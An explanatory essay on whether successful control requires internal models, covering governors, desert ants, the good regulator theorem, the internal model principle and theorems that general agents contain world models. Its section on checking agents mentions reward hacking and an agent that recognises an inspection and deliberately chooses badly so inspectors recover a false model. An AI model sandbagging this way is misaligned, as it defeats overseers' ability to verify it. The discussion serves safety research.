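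Delayed consequences can cause problems even for a governor. Many nineteenth-century governors "hunted", meaning that the engine repeatedly sped up and slowed down. By the time the arms had reduced the steam, the engine had already gained too much speed, and the correction then lasted too long. In 1868 James Clerk Maxwell worked out when such swings would die away. Engineers could often stop them by adding friction, without giving the governor any means of prediction. Some animals also prepare for winter well in advance without predicting it, by responding to the current day length. But if no present cue accompanies a later consequence, an agent that reacts only to what it senses will act too late.

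An agent may also make representation-hungry problems easier by changing the world. A librarian could put a red sticker on each book when it falls due, and even Herbert's successors could then collect the overdue ones. Many ants mark the way home with scent. Bechtel accepts that many tasks once thought to need concepts or other higher-level representations may not need them, but he thinks his defence of simpler representations still stands.

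### How a desert ant gets home

The Saharan ant *Cataglyphis* wanders in search of dead insects, often for more than a hundred metres, and when it finds one it runs back to the nest in a nearly straight line. A scent trail would soon evaporate on the hot sand, and the ant usually can't see the nest entrance, which is a small hole in the ground. Instead, it takes its direction from the sky, including the pattern of polarised light, and judges distance largely by its steps. Biologists call this method path integration.

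In principle, an ant can find its way back to its nest by keeping two running totals, without remembering the turns it took. When it walks a distance *s* in a direction θ, measured anticlockwise from east, it adds *s* cos θ to its east total and *s* sin θ to its north total. If it walks 40 metres north and 30 metres east from the nest, its totals are 30 east and 40 north. The nest is then √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres away, and the ant reaches it by going 3 metres west for every 4 metres south.

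If an experimenter picks up this ant at the food and puts it down 100 metres further east, it will run in the direction that would have been right before the move, for about the right distance, and then search for the nest. If the nest attracted the ant directly, it would turn towards the nest's actual position. Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf let ants walk 10 metres to food, then glued stilts of pig bristle to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts ran about 15 metres before they began to search, while those with shortened legs ran less than 6. When the ants later made both journeys on their altered legs, they got the distance about right.

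The ant therefore has an inner state that carries information about where the nest is, guides its run, and can be wrong. The totals bring it home because adding them up mirrors how movements across the ground add up, which is the kind of match that Shea calls exploitable. An opponent of representation might say that the state is only a relay with a long delay, like a clockwork toy that runs until its spring unwinds. That could explain an ant that only walked out and back along a channel, but not how an ant combines stretches in different directions. Ignoring what the totals stand for also makes it hard to explain why one ant reaches its nest and another searches empty sand.

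Fruit flies, which also keep track of their direction, provide more direct evidence. As a fly turns, even in the dark, a patch of activity moves around a ring of cells in its brain. When experimenters artificially shifted the patch, the fly turned in a way that brought the patch back to its earlier position. Researchers seek the same sort of evidence when they edit the activity of a neural network.

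The ant's home vector is a very small state map, since it gives the ant's position relative to the nest and nothing about what lies between. The rule for updating this vector adds a small part of a world model, because one could use it to predict how each step would change the ant's position on open ground, but not that a rock would block the way.

The vector doesn't have to be very accurate either. Small errors in direction and distance build up over a long trip, and an error of 5 per cent on a run of 100 metres would leave the ant 5 metres from a hole it could easily walk past. If it reaches the end of the vector without finding the nest, it walks in widening loops around that spot until it sees a familiar landmark or smells the entrance.

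## What the good regulator theorem and its successors prove

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to have proved that good control requires a model of the thing controlled. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. They wrote that their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and they applied it to the brain, arguing that a brain can regulate its owner's survival successfully and efficiently only if it learns by forming models of its surroundings. But Watt's governor keeps a steam engine steady, even though nobody could learn from it how quickly the engine would respond to more steam.

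### What Conant and Ashby proved

In their set-up, disturbances act on a system and a regulator responds. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances include the wind and the angle of the bird's flight, the system is the bird and the gun, the regulator is the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss.

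Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If each outcome *z* has probability p(*z*), the entropy in bits is H(Z) = −Σ p(*z*) log₂ p(*z*). It is 0 if the same thing always happens, and 1 if there are two equally likely outcomes. An optimal regulator makes the entropy as low as possible. This is an odd definition of success because it ignores which outcome occurs, so a hunter who misses every bird does as well as one who hits every bird.

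Suppose a regulator controls a room's temperature, and cold, mild and hot days are equally common. The table shows how the room feels for each combination of weather and action.

| Weather | Heater | Nothing | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Comfortable | Chilly | Chilly |
| Mild | Stuffy | Comfortable | Comfortable |
| Hot | Stuffy | Stuffy | Comfortable |

The proof has two steps:

1. In an optimal regulator, each state of the system leads to only one outcome. Suppose the regulator tosses a coin on cold days to choose between the heater and nothing, but always makes the room comfortable on other days. The room is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and chilly with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator uses the heater on every cold day, the entropy falls to zero. More generally, if one state leads to two outcomes, the regulator can lower the entropy by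 always producing whichever of them is more common overall, so it was not optimal.
2. An optimal regulator might still choose at random between actions with the same outcome, such as nothing and the fan on a mild day. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex. A regulator that avoids it takes exactly one action in each state, so its action is a function of the state, *r* = *h*(*s*).

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". But *h* is a policy in the terms used earlier for the cleaning robot. It specifies the heater for cold days but doesn't predict what the heater will do.

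The policy doesn't have to distinguish between the system's states. In the table, a regulator that runs the fan on both mild and hot days is optimal, and someone who saw only its actions could not tell those days apart. In a deep cellar that stays comfortable in all weather if the heater and fan are left alone, an optimal regulator can do nothing every day, without sensing the temperature. Doing nothing is still a function of the weather, but a constant one, as 0 × *x* is a function of *x*. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, which works through a similar example, concludes that it isn't sensible to call a constant regulator a model of anything.

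John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, pointed out a different problem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). Conant and Ashby's proof lets the regulator see the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to work out. A regulator that only repeated the state it was given would count as a model of even the most complicated system. Wentworth thought the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper might be the most misleading he had seen on a piece of mathematics.

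Conant and Ashby admitted that an unnecessarily complex regulator can be just as successful without being a model. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover every good regulator, even by their own definition of a model. It also applies only to regulators that are exactly optimal, which weakens their conclusion about the brain. For example, it doesn't apply to a regulator that keeps the room comfortable on 99 days in 100, which could choose its action by coin toss on some cold days.

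### When the task comes later

Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages. He first gave the regulator only indirect evidence about the system, such as a barometer reading, and had it maximise expected payoff instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then responds identically to any two readings that imply the same probabilities for the system's state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for a regulator that has imperfect knowledge and minimises entropy, a case Wentworth had left open. But neither result requires the regulator to estimate anything, since it could use a fixed table that matches each reading to an action.

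He then added a delay. The regulator sees some evidence, stores a summary of it, and only afterwards learns which task it faces. When it acts, it can use the summary but not the original evidence.

For example, suppose Ann looks at the sky and the barometer every evening and leaves a note for Ben, who does the outdoor jobs the next day. It is worth hanging out washing if the chance of rain is below 50 per cent, but worth varnishing the boat only if the chance is below 20 per cent.

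| What Ann sees | Chance of rain | Hang out washing? | Varnish the boat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| A red sunset | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| Steady pressure | 40% | Yes | No |
| Falling pressure | 80% | No | No |

If Ben only ever did washing, Ann could write "yes" or "no", and nobody could recover the chance of rain from her note. But if he might have either job, and she doesn't know which, she needs three different notes. High pressure and a red sunset can share a note because they call for the same decisions. The smallest set of notes that always lets Ben decide correctly therefore has exactly one note for each chance of rain. The notes could be percentages, colours or any other distinct labels.

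In general, let X be the early evidence, S the state of the system, M the stored summary, and Y the later information that determines the task. Wentworth proved that M must be equivalent to P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's states given the evidence, under these conditions:

- The regulator always makes the best possible decision.
- M contains no more information than those decisions require.
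- Whenever two pieces of evidence imply different probabilities for S, there is some Y for which the best decisions differ.

The condition on tasks is the more important one. It prevents Ann from using the same note for a 10 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of rain. Without the limit on memory, she could copy down the barometer reading and leave Ben to interpret it, so her note would contain the necessary information but no estimate of the weather. With both conditions, she has to keep every difference that matters to the chance of rain and discard the rest.

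The condition on tasks is also very strong. If the evidence could imply a 10 or an 11 per cent chance of rain, the agent would have to face a task worth doing at 10 per cent but not at 11. Few agents face tasks that varied. An agent with fewer tasks needs only the distinctions those tasks require, as critics of Hoffman found when they simulated animals with changing needs.

Ann's note is much closer to a representation than anything in the original theorem. It varies with the chance of rain, Ben acts on it, and it can be wrong if the barometer sticks. But it contains an estimate of how things are or will be, not a rule about what Ben's actions will do. Ben's own rules have to account for the fact that rain ruins varnish. Such a summary would be a world model only if the unknown S included how the surroundings respond to actions. Theorems about agents with many goals address that case more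 directly.

Wentworth's theorem assumes perfect decisions and the smallest possible memory. Training guarantees neither, so the theorem doesn't prove that a neural network trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models, although one reader wrote under his post that it made such conclusions provable. The theorem does suggest looking for models in systems that have to store what they learn before they find out what they will need it for.

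### The internal model principle

Engineers have their own theorem about control and models, known as the internal model principle. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved it in the mid-1970s for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add together. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* states roughly that a system that completely overcomes every disturbance of a certain kind must contain a part that can generate all those disturbances itself.

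Suppose, for example, that a car with basic cruise control reaches a long hill that would slow it by 8 km/h. The cruise control opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall in speed, restoring 3 km/h for every 1 km/h missing. The car settles at 2 km/h below the set speed, because a shortfall of 2 km/h restores 6 of the 8 km/h lost to the hill. It can't settle at the set speed, because the extra throttle would disappear along with the shortfall. A stronger response would make the shortfall smaller but never remove it, and the same is true of Watt's governor.

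An integrator solves the problem by adding up the error over time. Suppose that every second the cruise control adds half the current shortfall to a running total and opens the throttle far enough to restore that much speed.

| Seconds on the hill | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total (km/h restored) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Shortfall (km/h) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

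Once the shortfall is gone, the total stops changing, and the throttle keeps supplying the missing 8 km/h without further input. The integrator can cancel a constant disturbance because it can generate a constant signal by itself. A constant disturbance *d* obeys d*d*/d*t* = 0. The running total *z* obeys d*z*/d*t* = *ce*, where *e* is the error and *c* is a constant, which becomes d*z*/d*t* = 0 when the error is zero. To cancel a regular rocking motion in the same way, a controller would need an oscillator with the same frequency.

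Engineers use this to design controllers. In *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020), the designer writes an equation that generates the disturbance and includes it in the controller. This also improves on Conant and Ashby's view of control by error, which they considered primitive because the regulator can react only after something has gone wrong. They preferred the example of a cow, whose skin detects cold air so that its body can produce heat before its blood cools. The car does have to slow down before its controller reacts, but the integrator then removes the error completely.

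The running total can plausibly be called a representation, for much the same reasons as the desert ant's totals. It comes to match the drag of the hill, the throttle depends on it, and it can be wrong, as it is when the car passes the top of the hill and briefly goes too fast. But it represents very little. A headwind or a heavy trailer could produce the same total, and the only assumption built into the integrator about any of these loads is that they stay constant.

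The conditions of the theorem explain why the controller must have an integrator. If an engineer knew that the hill would slow the car by exactly 8 km/h, she could open the throttle by a fixed extra amount and leave out the integrator, but this would stop working once someone put luggage in the boot. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, therefore requires regulation to stay perfect when the system changes, and argues that this takes both error feedback and an internal model. He described the result as capturing only a primitive kind of intelligence, and left learning and adaptation as open questions.

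Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, identify four assumptions behind a more general version that Wonham developed:

- The environment affects the controller and the thing it controls, but neither affects the environment.
- The whole system reaches its target from any starting point and then stays there.
- Once the system is on target, the controller runs without needing input.
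- When the system is on target, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

Many ordinary controllers violate the third assumption. For example, a cruise control that may stray from its set speed by up to 1 km/h has to keep reacting to bumps in the road to stay within that margin. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to justify in practice. They show that without this assumption, the controller still has a model in the mathematical sense, but the model is of the car, the hill and the controller together.

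That mathematical sense is also weaker than the word "internal" suggests. For Baltieri and colleagues, a model is a mapping from the states of one system to the states of a simpler one that changes in step with it. The mapping belongs to the designer's description of the two systems, and the controller need not contain any mechanism that uses it. In the cruise control, an engineer could point to the register that holds the running total, but a living cell might have no such identifiable part. According to *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010), one should be able to recast any system that adapts to a lasting change as one that integrates its error. But a biologist may have to choose new variables to do this, and no single molecule need then correspond to the total.

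### Doorstops with beliefs

The same four researchers also proved a theorem that needs far fewer assumptions, at least in a deterministic world that changes in steps. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) describe an agent whose state determines its action. The environment changes in response and sends back a signal, which updates the agent's state. An observer chooses a goal by listing the acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent counts as a good regulator if these combinations include a set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

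For instance, suppose a thermostat has the task of keeping a room between 18 and 22 degrees. The room warms by a degree a minute with the heating on and cools by a degree a minute with it off. The thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools to 18, switches it off when the room warms to 22, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the room starts at 20, its temperature will rise and fall between these limits for ever. These are the combinations that then occur:

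| State of the thermostat | Possible temperatures |
|---|---|
| On | 18, 19, 20, 21 |
| Off | 19, 20, 21, 22 |

Virgo and colleagues treat each row as a belief. When the thermostat is on, an observer can interpret it as believing that the room is between 18 and 21 degrees. The beliefs also change sensibly. A person who believed this, and knew that the heating was on, would expect the room to be between 19 and 22 degrees a minute later. If she then received a signal that it had reached 22, she would believe that it was 22. The same signal switches the thermostat off, and its new belief is that the room is between 19 and 22. This is vaguer than her belief but consistent with it, and the theorem allows an agent to forget things in this way.

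Under their theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that it updates consistently and that always imply that it is meeting its goal. The agent doesn't have to observe the whole environment, and its goal can concern its own body, such as its temperature, instead of its surroundings.

The proof is short because the beliefs are just the set of safe combinations, sorted by the agent's state. As long as the thermostat and the room stay within that set, the attributed beliefs can't be false. They could become false if someone opened a window in January and the room fell to 12 degrees. But as with Whyte's definition of belief, the truth of these beliefs can't independently explain why the thermostat succeeds.

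The observer also makes several choices that the physical facts leave open, including which thing to treat as the agent and what goal to give it. The definition of a good regulator treats agent and environment almost symmetrically, so an observer could treat the room as the agent that regulates the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues accept this and compare their approach to Dennett's intentional stance, in which someone predicts what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. They think it makes little sense to ask which interpretation is correct, unless the question is about something outside the system, such as what its designer intended.

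They also accept that the model can be trivial. The theorem applies to a doorstop as long as the door stays open, even though the doorstop has only one state and so its attributed belief about the door never changes. At the other extreme, a detective's state changes with each clue, and the beliefs the theorem would attribute to her reflect what she has found out.

Virgo and colleagues want a way to remove the trivial parts of an interpretation but do not offer one. A crude measure is how much information the agent's state carries about the environment, though this shows only that the two are correlated, not that the agent uses the information. The doorstop's state carries none. Over a full cycle, the temperature of the thermostat's room has an entropy of 2.25 bits, and learning whether the heating is on reduces this to 2 bits, so the thermostat's state carries a quarter of a bit about the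 temperature. The detective's state presumably carries a great deal about the crime.

Virgo and colleagues suggest that their result could make the idea of a model acceptable again to researchers who explain behaviour by how an agent and its surroundings affect each other. It may, but it also makes the claim that success needs representation less significant. If even a doorstop has a model, having one is no achievement and does not explain how the door stays open. Virgo and colleagues write that their models arise from a system's dynamics and do not explain them. The doorstop's belief also fails Ramsey's job description challenge, because it does nothing.

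The detective's beliefs do serve a purpose. On Monday a witness tells her that the gardener owns a boat, but she has no use for the fact until Thursday, when she learns that the murderer left by river. The witness has gone home by then, so, like Ben, she can act on what she was told only if something in her has kept it.

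## Why an agent with many goals must encode its environment's dynamics

A detective deciding whether to search a boat or wait for the gardener to use it needs to know the current facts and have some idea of what would follow from each choice. An agent with one task can often manage without knowing the consequences of its choices, because a fixed rule will do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that has to be ready for many different tasks can't manage without this knowledge. Under those conditions, an observer could work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

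This result supports the prediction claim far more directly than the good regulator theorem, which shows only that certain regulators follow a policy. The result also doesn't depend on the agent's internal structure or how it was trained.

### The agent and its goals

The environment is like the cleaning robot's flat. It has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. Richens and colleagues make four further assumptions:

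- The agent can get from any state to any other, though it may take many attempts.
- The transition probabilities never change, and they depend only on the current state and the action.
- The agent can always tell which state it is in.
- The agent never chooses at random, so the same goal and the same history always lead to the same action.

A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the study, then returning to the charger. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine itself, in a fixed series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot should look for an engineer,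 but if engineers are hard to find, attempting the repair may be better.

No agent can achieve every goal every time, so Richens and colleagues compare the agent with the best possible policy. They use a regret bound, under which an agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal, up to depth *n*, is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time.

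A world model here means an estimate of every transition probability with a known limit on its error, so a state map would not count.

### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

Suppose damp weather has made the robot's study door stick more, so that a push from the hall now works only seven times in ten. An observer who doesn't know this wants to find it out from the robot, which can't talk. She puts the robot in the kitchen and gives it a goal with two alternatives:

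- Go right first, and then get through the door at most *k* times in ten tries.
- Go left first, and then get through the door more than *k* times in ten tries.

After each try, the robot returns to the hall if it left, then pushes the door again. It can't affect how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which alternative to attempt, and its first move reveals that decision. The table shows the chance of success for some values of *k*.

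| *k* | At most *k* | More than *k* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

The observer repeats the offer with increasing values of *k*. A robot that always makes the better choice will switch from "more than" to "at most" between *k* = 6 and *k* = 7. From that switch, the observer can infer that the door's chance of opening is between about 0.645 and 0.741. With 100 tries, the switch would come between *k* = 69 and *k* = 70, and the range would narrow to between about 0.694 and 0.704.

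An imperfect robot may make the worse choice only when the two chances are close. If δ is 0.1, it can do so only when the worse chance is at least nine-tenths of the better one. That never happens in the table, so the robot still has to switch at the same place. If δ is 0.5, it can choose either way at *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, though not at 5 or 8. It might then first choose "at most" at 6, 7 or 8, which would suggest a probability of roughly 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

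The robot must be more exact when it has more tries. Suppose it has 1,000 tries and behaves as if the door opened six times in ten. It will choose "at most 650" openings over "more than 650". The door really opens about 700 times, so that choice will succeed less than one time in a thousand, and a robot with a low failure rate can't make it.

The observer can recover the robot's whole table of transition probabilities by asking about every room, action and result. But she must already know that the robot is competent, because if its first move had nothing to do with the door, she would learn nothing from the point at which it switched.

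Richens and colleagues point out that recovering a world model from an agent's policy and goals completes a set of three problems. The other two are planning, which finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a world model.

### How accurate the recovered model is

If P is the true transition probability and P̂ is the observer's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

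|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each try adds two sub-goals, pushing the door and getting the required result, and the first move adds one more, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21. For the sticky door, 2P(1 − P) is 0.42. If δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 when the depth *n* is 51, which allows 25 tries. Making the maximum error ten times smaller, about 0.01, takes goals about a hundred times deeper, with *n* at 5,001.

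Depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, but if it does at least that well on goals of depth 451, the error is again at most 0.10. The formula covers every case, though for a nearly perfect agent the error shrinks faster than the formula's bound.

Rare events are an exception. For an event that happens once in a thousand attempts, the limit on the error at *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself. In 25 tries, even a perfect agent would choose "at most 0" over "more than 0" for any event with a chance below about 2.7 per cent. It would therefore make the same choice whether an accident had a one-in-a-thousand chance or was impossible, and Richens and colleagues accept that an agent may not have to learn about such events.

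In a simpler version of the procedure, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the sticky door, three successes in a row (34 per cent) are more likely than a single failure (30 per cent), but four in a row (24 per cent) are not. The agent's choices in those two cases show that the probability of success is between about 0.68 and 0.72. The researchers tested this version in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which the agents learned about from between 500 and 10,000 random steps.

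With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Using goals deeper than 100 hardly reduced the error further, presumably because most of what remained came from the agents' mistakes about the environment. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked well when an agent did well on average.

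These agents had all learned explicit world models and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a world model from choices alone when the agent is known to have one. It provides no evidence that agents trained without a world model contain one.

Every agent failed on some goals, and this may be typical. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that in a large environment no agent can realistically meet a useful standard for every goal, because a few hard goals are enough to make the guarantee uninformative. It proposes certifying only part of an agent's world model, using a small set of goals on which testers can check the agent's performance. This fits the original proof, which needs only *n* goals of the kind described above for each transition, although the theorem is stated for all goals.

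### Immediate goals and single rewards

Suppose the robot's goals concern only the next step, such as being in the study one move from now. From the hall it should go right, whether the door opens seven times in ten or one time in ten, because going left never gets it there. Richens and colleagues proved that agents with only such immediate goals need no world model. Even if an agent is perfect at these goals, its choices don't narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability.

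The proof uses an environment in which every action available in a state has the same effects. All choices are then equally good, so a perfect agent can make any of them. An observer therefore can't use the agent's behavior to narrow down the chance of getting from one state to another, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

In most environments, though, the actions do differ, and an agent's choices show which one is better, but not by how much. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) of Dovetail Research measured this sort of information in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Their agent has a single reward instead of many goals. Each state has a fixed score, and the agent tries to maximise its score over time.

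If an observer considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely and then learns which policy is best for the reward, she gains exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. The cleaning robot has three rooms and two actions, so learning its best policy provides 3 bits.

There are 2³ = 8 ways to choose left or right in three rooms. Swapping the effects of left and right in one room would change the best choice in that room, and the new environment would be just as likely as the old one. By symmetry, each of the eight policies is best in exactly one-eighth of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out seven-eighths of them, equivalent to halving the possibilities three times.

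In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the same formula gives about 46 bits. A complete world model would contain 1,900 independent probabilities, and computers often use 64 bits to store one of them. An agent with one goal may therefore need to encode very little about its environment, even if it performs perfectly.

The figure also depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who knew beforehand that the study was on the right would learn almost nothing from watching the robot go right.

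### Agents that randomise or cannot see everything

Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*". It will succeed half the time whatever *k* is, which is at least half as often as the best policy. It therefore meets the standard for δ = 0.5 on these goals, but nothing about the door can be inferred from its choices.

Cifuentes (2026) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that this escape works only when δ is at least 0.5. Below that, the agent has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the chances are far enough apart, so an observer can find the switch by recording how often it makes each choice. The error bound is larger than for an agent that never randomises. For the sticky door with δ = 0.1, it is about 0.18 instead of 0.10 at depth 51, but only 0.012 instead of 0.010 at depth 5,001.

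Cifuentes also proved that simpler goals are enough. If δ is below 0.5, an observer can recover the probabilities from choices between just two sequences, such as four successes in a row or one failure. An agent must be very versatile to handle both "at most six times in ten tries", which covers 848 different orders of success and failure, and "more than six", which covers the other 176.

His result for agents with poor senses is stranger. Suppose the robot's sensors break and every room looks the same. It can still wander at random until it happens to reach the hall and push the door, and since the goals have no time limit, this works as well as any other way of moving. The only decision that matters is still the first one. To choose well, the robot must encode how often the door opens, even though it can't see the door or tell when it has gone through.

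Cifuentes notes that this happens because the goals refer to the real rooms and not to what the robot senses. If its goals concerned only its observations, and every room looked the same, the robot could perform perfectly without encoding anything about the flat. He leaves open how much an observer could recover when the senses supply only some information. He also suspects that the theorem might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

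### Changed environments and memory

All these agents face new goals in an environment that stays the same. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents whose environment changes. It proves that an agent that does well across a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

Transition probabilities don't always show what causes what. Suppose that when the robot presses a switch, a pump starts and a lamp lights at the same moment. The robot can predict both without knowing whether the pump powers the lamp or the lamp's circuit starts the pump. It doesn't need to know this to choose its actions in the flat as it is. But if someone removes the bulb, it does need to know in order to predict whether the pump will still start. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly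 more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent knows which change has occurred. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that have to find this out for themselves. Suppose two environments look the same at some point on the way to a goal but require different actions there. An agent that responded only to what it saw would do badly in at least one of them. The paper proves that if an agent does well enough in both, its memory at that point must differ between them.

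One test of this used small neural networks trained in a simulated corridor that ended in a fork. In each episode, the network had to reach the end of one arm, either the upper or the lower. The up and down controls were swapped in half the episodes, and the network could discover this only by trying them. Choosing an arm by guessing would succeed half the time.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
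| No memory | 19% |
| A record of the last few steps | 88% |
| Longer memory of positions | 75% |
| Longer memory of positions and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but the controls are labelled | 100% |

The agent without memory did worse than random guessing because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. When the other agents first reached the fork, a probe of their internal activity could not detect whether the controls were swapped, because they had seen no evidence either way. After they had tried an arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97 per cent of the time.

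Such a difference in memory is closer to a representation than anything else in these theorems. It varies with the state of the controls, and it must affect the agent's behaviour, because nothing else at the fork could make the agent act differently. It could also be wrong, for example if someone swapped the controls back while the agent was returning to the fork. But it only has to mark which of two situations the agent is in, so it is a state map and not yet a world model.

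In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues show that an observer can decode the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory, assuming the memory already contains enough to evaluate a set of additional goals that each test a prediction about the next step. That assumption is close to assuming the conclusion. In the corridor, a decoder that used the memory of positions still predicted the next position at the fork wrongly 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common result.

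### Using an extracted model to check an agent

Many proposals for AI safety depend on having a good predictive model of an agent's surroundings, so that people can check what a plan would lead to before the agent carries it out. But agents may become competent in environments that nobody has modelled, so Richens and colleagues suggest using their procedure to extract the model from the agent itself. In *General agents need world models*, a poster they presented at a conference in 2025, they describe using the extracted model to verify the agent's plans and behaviour.

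An advantage of this proposal is that the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks. Researchers particularly worry that on such tasks an agent will reward hack, which means getting a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Unlike a probe, the procedure needs only the agent's choices, so an inspector could use it on a system whose owner keeps its internal workings secret.

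An inspector may also want to know what the agent believes about its environment. If the agent acts consistently on its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its errors. For instance, she might discover that a robot treats a locked fire door as one that usually opens. But if the agent plans badly, its choices may not reveal everything it has learned.

The proposal is still a long way from practical use. The small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result, and the inspector needs several of the agent's choices for each. A realistic environment would have far more combinations, and Richens and colleagues leave methods that could handle them to future work. The method is also weak on rare events, which may include the accidents that inspectors most want to prevent. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the agent tries to achieve the goals in the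 test. If the agent recognised the inspection and made poor choices on purpose, the inspector could recover a false model.

### What the agent does with the information

Richens and colleagues changed "need" to "contain" in their paper's title between the poster and the current version. "Contain" is better because "need" suggests that the agent has to consult a world model to succeed, whereas they proved that the information is present in the agent's policy. They state that this doesn't show that the agent uses the information for planning, and that they can't draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

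Even the word "contain" could mislead by suggesting a separate component. The robot could satisfy the observer at the study door with a stored list of numbers, such as "for ten tries, switch at 7" and "for a hundred tries, switch at 70". Like the walker's list of routes, this list would let an observer make predictions that the robot itself never needed to make.

However, nobody could extend such a list to every goal, even in a small environment, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, as Cifuentes points out. An agent that did well on all of them would have to work out its choices from something more compact, and a table of transition probabilities is an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect a very general agent to use a world model. But the proof doesn't include this argument about storage, and the argument is weaker for real agents,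 which do well on far fewer goals.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". Their theorem still allows model-free learning to produce a general agent, but implies that the agent would contain an implicit world model. Richens and colleagues present their work partly as an answer to Brooks. But his robots had only a few fixed behaviours, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and an implicit model is not the kind he rejected.

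A more serious doubt concerns the goals used in the proof. They require the agent to judge which of two events is more likely, but Cifuentes's blind robot shows that they don't require it to move intelligently. Harwood and colleagues call these goals unnatural because succeeding at them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. It is not very surprising that an agent must encode these probabilities to judge correctly which event is more likely.

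Skilled action may not involve such bets. A fielder might catch nearly every ball she can reach but be very bad at predicting whether she will catch more than six of the next ten. The theorem doesn't apply to her, so it gives no reason to think her catching depends on a world model.

Richens and colleagues can reply that many ordinary tasks involve weighing chances, as when the maintenance robot decides whether to attempt the repair. They also think that many other sets of goals would force an agent to encode the same information, which is plausible, but they leave identifying those sets to future work. Until someone does, the theorem is best understood as applying to agents that have to choose between uncertain long-term alternatives, and we can conclude little from it about agents whose skill lies in carrying out one of them.

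### Who chooses the states

The theorem also starts from a list of states that the theorist chose. The observer's goals refer to the kitchen, the hall and the study, and she can recover nothing from the robot's choices unless it can pursue goals described in those terms.

A follower of Rorty could therefore accept the whole proof. She would read it as showing that an agent with many goals must encode how its environment responds, under a description that somebody chose. Another theorist might divide the same flat into carpeted and tiled areas, or into ten-centimetre squares. An agent that did well on goals stated in those terms would encode different probabilities, and no such set of probabilities would describe the flat as it is in itself.

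A realist might answer that the theorist chooses the states but not how often the door opens. A robot that encodes that probability as 0.3 instead of 0.7 will make the wrong choices, however anyone describes its mistake. The theorist isn't entirely free to choose the states either, because the layout of the flat rules out some descriptions. Suppose she counts the kitchen and the study as a single state called "end room". Going left from an end room then leads to the hall if the robot is in the study, but nowhere if it is in the kitchen. The probability of reaching the hall no longer depends only on the state and the action, so the theorem doesn't apply.

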